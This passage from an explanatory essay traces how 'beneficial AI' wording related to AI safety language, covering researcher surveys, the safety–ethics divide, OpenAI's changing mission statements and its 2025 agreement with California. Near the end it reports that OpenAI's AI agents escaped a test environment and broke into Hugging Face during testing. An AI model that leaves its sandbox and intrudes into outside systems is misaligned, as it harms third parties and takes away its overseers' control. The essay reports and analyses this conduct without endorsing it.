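A newer survey had similar results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 (a response rate of 7.6%). An open-ended question asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control, a separate category. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

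O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys because asking about the probability of extinction leaves little room for other concerns. This is a fair objection to the extinction questions, but the two sets of results are compatible. Somebody can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already happening. O'Donovan's team asked their question only once, so they cannot show a trend.

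### Other explanations for the rise

The funding came at almost the same time as the phrase. FLI published the letter on 11 January 2015, announced Musk's donation on 15 January and opened the grants competition on 22 January. A researcher who became interested in beneficial AI that month may have been drawn by the wording, the names on the letter or the prospect of a grant, and no later survey can separate these influences.

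Technical papers also made the subject easier to work on. Roytburg and Miller write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophical concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda in 2016. Its five problems, which included harmful side effects and systems that collect a reward without doing the task, were ones a machine-learning student could start on. The title used "safety" rather than "beneficial", which suggests that a tractable problem could do as much as a friendly adjective to make safety research respectable.

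AI progress could also explain the rise in the table. Most of the rise happened before ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched, so earlier advances would have to account for it. Progress is also the most likely reason some researchers changed their minds about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts how, in May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the gentle 2015 letter. The new statement did not mention benefits. The "beneficial AI" language of the previous eight years may have made people more willing to sign, but the great improvement in AI over that time seems a simpler explanation.

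Familiarity with safety research may matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. If learning about the arguments makes people worry, then FLI's conferences could have worked by teaching people, whatever the conferences were called. But people who already worry could also be more likely to read about safety.

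An experiment could settle some of this by giving researchers the same agenda, titled either "AI safety" or "beneficial AI", and asking whether they would sign it or apply for its grants. The closest test in the AI Impacts surveys made a smaller change. In 2023, half of the respondents saw an ethics topic, measuring and reducing bias in AI models, added to a list of four other examples of safety research. With those four already listed, the addition made no detectable difference to how much safety research respondents wanted (p = 0.56).

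Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. This shows that wording can affect estimates of danger, but not that the word "beneficial" affects willingness to do safety research.

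### Common ground between safety and ethics

The phrase also served to cover both AI ethics and safety. FLI's priorities document had put unemployment, inequality and privacy ahead of loss of control. Similarly, the Partnership on AI's first working groups, listed in its *Progress Through Partnership*, included one on fairness, transparency and accountability and another on safety-critical AI.

Several academics tried to turn this arrangement into an alliance. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed replacing the dispute over timing with a division between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. This would put ethicists and safety researchers on the same side.

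Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a more practical case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that policies and collaborations set up now for problems such as privacy and biased algorithms could shape what happens when AI is much more capable. People working on today's problems could also learn from the forecasts of people working on long-term concerns.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, used "safe and beneficial for humanity" to describe the aim of the whole community, ethicists included. They objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because each label bundles four separate questions:

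- how advanced the AI systems are;
- how far in the future their effects will be felt;
- how certain those effects are;
- how extreme they are.

Once these are separate, some neglected topics appear, such as the long-term effects of present-day systems. A biased algorithm already in use, for example, could entrench an injustice for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought the labels made people misread each other. For example, Etzioni had argued against Bostrom with survey data showing that few experts expected superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

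People can agree on a phrase without agreeing on the reasons for it. *Bridging the gap* recommends this kind of agreement for AI policy. The legal term is "incompletely theorized agreement", which means that people settle on a course of action and leave their deeper disagreements unresolved. The open letter was arguably such an agreement already.

However, the two communities still mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them using a list of keywords for each field. They found that 83% of co-author links joined people in the same category. Only 9.5% of papers used terms from both lists, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Still, half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists. Because the data start in 2020, they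 can't show whether the gap was wider before 2015, but they do show that the fields had not merged after five to ten years of talk about beneficial AI.

Roytburg and Miller trace the separation between AI safety and AI ethics to two complaints, and using the word "beneficial" resolves neither. Ethicists say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers find calls for justice hard to turn into engineering.

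*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, suggests another reason. It describes a safety community that grew through its own web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, with large donations from people sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. If this account is right, much of the field did not need mainstream AI researchers' approval, because it had its own money and readers. This weakens the claim that a respectable phrase made safety research possible, and helps explain why the field stayed separate from ethics.

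### On whose terms

Some recent writers would rather broaden the meaning of "safety" than rely on the word "beneficial". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying safety to existential risk shuts out researchers who care about safe systems but doubt extreme scenarios, and may make them resist safety measures in general. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research, so work on discrimination would automatically qualify. They acknowledge that safety researchers and organisations often do not use the word that way.

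A shared name can also favour the group that used it first. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how safety research treats anti-Blackness, warns against reading its findings as a case for absorbing research on race "into safety on safety's existing terms". In 2019, Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark made a related criticism of published value statements for ethical AI, arguing that the statements adopt some of the critics' language but keep decisions with technical experts.

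Access Now, a digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI hoping to help ensure that AI is used "for the benefit of people and society", as it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020. In its resignation letter, Access Now repeated that phrase and said it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also saw a shrinking role for civil society. It wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership's work to match that position.

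Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, asked for more time. She told VentureBeat (*Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, 2020) that the organisation had run programmes for only two years and was beginning to see companies make small changes. She mentioned a deepfake-detection contest in which Facebook and Microsoft had taken part. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies it had influenced, which makes her reply hard to check. However, Access Now was one of more than a hundred members, and the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International were still members at the time, although both had supported bans on facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft, which sold it, were members too. All of them could endorse AI that benefits people and society, but they disagreed about whether facial recognition did.

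## Whether benefit wording weakened the language of safety

Critics who say that benefit wording softened the talk of safety may mean that companies using it began to mention danger less often, describe it more vaguely, or promise less about preventing it. A company can make one of these changes without the others. In the autumn of 2025, for example, OpenAI published a mission statement without the word "safe" within weeks of confirming, in an agreement with California, that a committee could stop it from releasing a model.

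### What "most likely to benefit" permits

OpenAI's founding goal was to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Taken literally, this is a rule about the probability of a good outcome, and it ignores how bad the other outcomes are. Suppose a laboratory must choose between two projects with these invented chances:

| | Benefit | No effect | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
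| Project A | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Project B | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

A laboratory following the literal rule would pick Project A because it is more likely to benefit humanity, even though it is twenty times as likely as Project B to end in catastrophe. A laboratory that refused to accept more than a 0.5% chance of catastrophe would pick B.

Someone who weighs benefits against risks would probably pick Project B too. If a benefit counts as +100, no effect as 0 and a catastrophe as −10,000, the probability-weighted total is 98 − 200 = −102 for Project A and 90 − 10 = +80 for Project B. Project A scores higher only if a catastrophe is less than about 4.2 times as bad as the benefit is good. Hardly anyone would give human extinction so little weight, but a company that counts only its own financial losses might, because it can't lose more than it owns. The wording is therefore lax only if whoever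 applies it undercounts the losses.

OpenAI's later mission uses a stricter verb: to "ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity. This comes close to FLI's 2015 definition of "robust" as guaranteed benefit. A 2% chance of catastrophe would be hard to reconcile with that mission. But nobody can literally ensure this outcome, so OpenAI still has to decide how much risk is compatible with the mission.

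### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's reply

Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander raised a serious objection to OpenAI's plan in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined people in 1920 who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb. To prevent this, they invented a bomb that anyone could build from car parts and posted the instructions to every household, and the world blew up within a week.

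Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would probably keep the occasional bad actor in check. Alexander thought this assumed the hard problem was already solved, since it treated a superintelligent machine as a tool that somebody could use. He pictured a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. Testing is slow, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise equal. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and make up for the delay. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

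The argument assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to adjust, and that such a system is difficult to control. Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy, because openness would then stop a single owner from gaining too much power. But he thought monopoly was a far smaller danger than extinction. People had once been terrified of Microsoft's dominance too, and then its competitors caught up. He also admitted that OpenAI's founders might know something he didn't, since several of them had read Bostrom.

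The Future of Life Institute republished the essay. It also reached OpenAI when the anonymous correspondent who warned Musk about open-sourcing in January 2016 sent him a link. Sutskever replied the same morning and restated Alexander's argument without disputing it. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, because the "open" in its name meant sharing the benefits, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

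In this case the vagueness of "benefit" allowed for caution, because OpenAI could hold back dangerous research without changing its goal. It could also hold back research to protect its business, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. In answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) published part of Sutskever's email to show that Musk had never expected the company to open-source AGI. The quotation omits both the sentence about hard takeoff and Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was good for recruitment.

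### Critics of the word and critics of the company

Alexander objected to publishing the research, not to the word "benefit". Most later critics have also objected to OpenAI's actions. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company in March 2025 of rewriting its safety history. His accusation concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first refused to release in full because people might misuse it. At the time, many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Strong language about danger can also be good advertising, so a company that uses more of it isn't necessarily being more careful.

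Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, opposed a plan to take control of the company away from its nonprofit parent. Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed FLI's letter ten years earlier, signed this one too, as did Margaret Mitchell, who is known for her work on AI ethics. The signatories relied mainly on the benefit wording. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, that building AGI was only a means to this, and that a structure serving investors would betray the purpose. They also described the purpose as "safely developing AGI for the benefit of humanity", so they counted safety as part of benefit.

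Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, came closest to blaming the wording itself. In an article for The Fletcher School, he described finding that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax return. Since neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's now mentions safety, he argued, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it" (quoted by Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). However, he objected to OpenAI removing "safely", not to its keeping "benefits", and he took the deletion as a sign that profit now came first.

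### OpenAI's texts in date order

OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" once before. Its founding announcement called for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's current page (2015) says "as possible". Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, copied the text with "safely" just before midnight on the day of the launch, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it with "safely" the next day. But The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated the day of the launch, lacks the word, and so does Alexander's quotation six days later. It seems more likely that OpenAI edited its page within the first week than that two writers shortened the phrase in the same way. The reason is unknown, but the original phrase was clumsy, and an editor may have cut the word for style.

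OpenAI soon mentioned safety again, and more prominently. By June 2016 it described its mission as to "build safe AI" and spread the benefits widely (OpenAI (2016)). When it had 60 staff, its "About" page described the mission as building "safe AGI" (OpenAI).

The nonprofit's tax returns give the longest run of comparable texts. Each year's Form 990 asks for a brief description of the organisation's mission, and the tax authority can use the answer to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the answers:

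| Tax year | Main change | "Safe" AI | "Safely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Original text: OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI | Yes | No |
| 2018–2019 | Drops the wish to share its plans and capabilities openly | Yes | No |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" | Yes | No |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself develop and deploy safe AI | Yes | No |
| 2022–2023 | Adds that AI "safely benefits humanity" | Yes | Yes |
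| 2024 | Cut to one sentence: AGI should benefit all of humanity | No | No |

Gioino wrote in Fortune that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing, but her own year-by-year list shows it in only two. The adjective "safe" appeared in all eight filings before 2024. Safety therefore became slightly more prominent in these statements until it disappeared. In November 2024, Altman signed the last version that mentions safety, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. The 2024 return became public a year later.

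The sentence in the 2024 return was already more than six years old. OpenAI had used it to open its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, and the rest of the Charter makes the wording look less clearly like softening. In it, OpenAI promises "the research required to make AGI safe". It also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful, well-intentioned rival that comes close to building AGI first, typically once the rival has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. No commitment in the 2015 announcement was nearly as demanding, and OpenAI made this one under a mission sentence that doesn't mention safety.

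OpenAI also wrote the sentence into its legal purpose. Not for Private Gain dates the amended certificate of incorporation to 23 April 2020. Field attributed the longer clause about safe development to the original certificate, but it was probably added in this amendment. For the next few years, the tax returns and the certificate described the mission in different words. The 2024 return brought its wording closer to the certificate's, which may be all that its drafters intended. Gioino quoted OpenAI's explanation that its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

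When OpenAI had to explain its mission to outsiders, it repeatedly added "safe" back. In the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), OpenAI told investors that the mission was to ensure that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity", and that this came before profit. In its 2024 reply to Musk, the company wrote that the mission "means both building safe and beneficial AGI" and spreading the benefits. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that it was committed to "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity". These descriptions suggest that OpenAI treats safety as part of benefit, at least when writing to investors or regulators, but they are weaker evidence about how it makes decisions.

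OpenAI described danger more explicitly over the same years. In 2015 its founders wrote that AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". By 2023 the company was warning that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world", in a passage quoted in *Not for Private Gain*. Altman also signed that year's statement on the risk of extinction. *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment research blog, discusses AI that can improve itself and its need to "avoid catastrophic behavior". These texts should have become vaguer if benefit wording had made danger harder to name.

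### The agreement with California

Commitments matter more than vocabulary, and the most important recent ones date from October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because the nonprofit held charitable assets. They had a strong position because OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity, though vaguely worded, was in a legal document they could enforce. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI* describes how the company had to accept 20 requirements to get its plan through.

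Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's new company has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The company must also publish the Charter.

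This largely answers Ebrahim, but it depends heavily on the meaning of "benefit". The directors must decide safety questions by asking whether AGI will benefit all of humanity. That rule is strict if AGI has to be safe to count as beneficial. Otherwise, a director could approve something like Project A by being optimistic about the losses. Musk's lawsuit might have clarified what the mission requires, but he lost because he filed too late, and there was no ruling on the mission.

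The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2026) reports this testimony but finds no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff to help it oversee the company. OpenAI has also never published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell how far the committee's approval right extends. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stopping a release would not have prevented this, because the agents did it during testing. The committee could have demanded safer tests, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes.

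Not for Private Gain also found a weaker commitment in OpenAI's safety rules. The company's Preparedness Framework commits it to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous ability, and to work with outside testers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. It omits the commitment to stop and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The older framework remains in force, but only the newer one exposes OpenAI to penalties under the Californian law. The group campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring, so it has reason to read the change harshly, but OpenAI can more easily break a commitment that carries no penalty. This is probably the best example of safety language weakening since 2015, but it happened in documents devoted entirely to safety, and the benefit wording of OpenAI's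 mission had no obvious part in it.

### Money, politics and FLI's later language

Investors' financial terms explain OpenAI's restructuring better than its benefit wording does. Gioino reported that in late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits and left the nonprofit with only about a quarter of the shares, although the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors. OpenAI had written the benefit sentence long before these investors arrived, and the sentence made their demands harder to meet.

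Politics also affected the use of the word "safety". In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither new name includes the word "beneficial".

FLI did more than anyone to promote the phrase "beneficial AI", yet its own language became much blunter, which would be surprising if the phrase made people complacent. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. FLI also kept the old vocabulary. The page on which Conn reprinted OpenAI's announcement now describes FLI's work as steering technology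 "towards benefitting life and away from extreme large-scale risks".

OpenAI took a much smaller step in the same direction in August 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in and a preliminary finding that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking, OpenAI promised new safeguards and an updated Preparedness Framework. According to Not for Private Gain, it also said it would slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.
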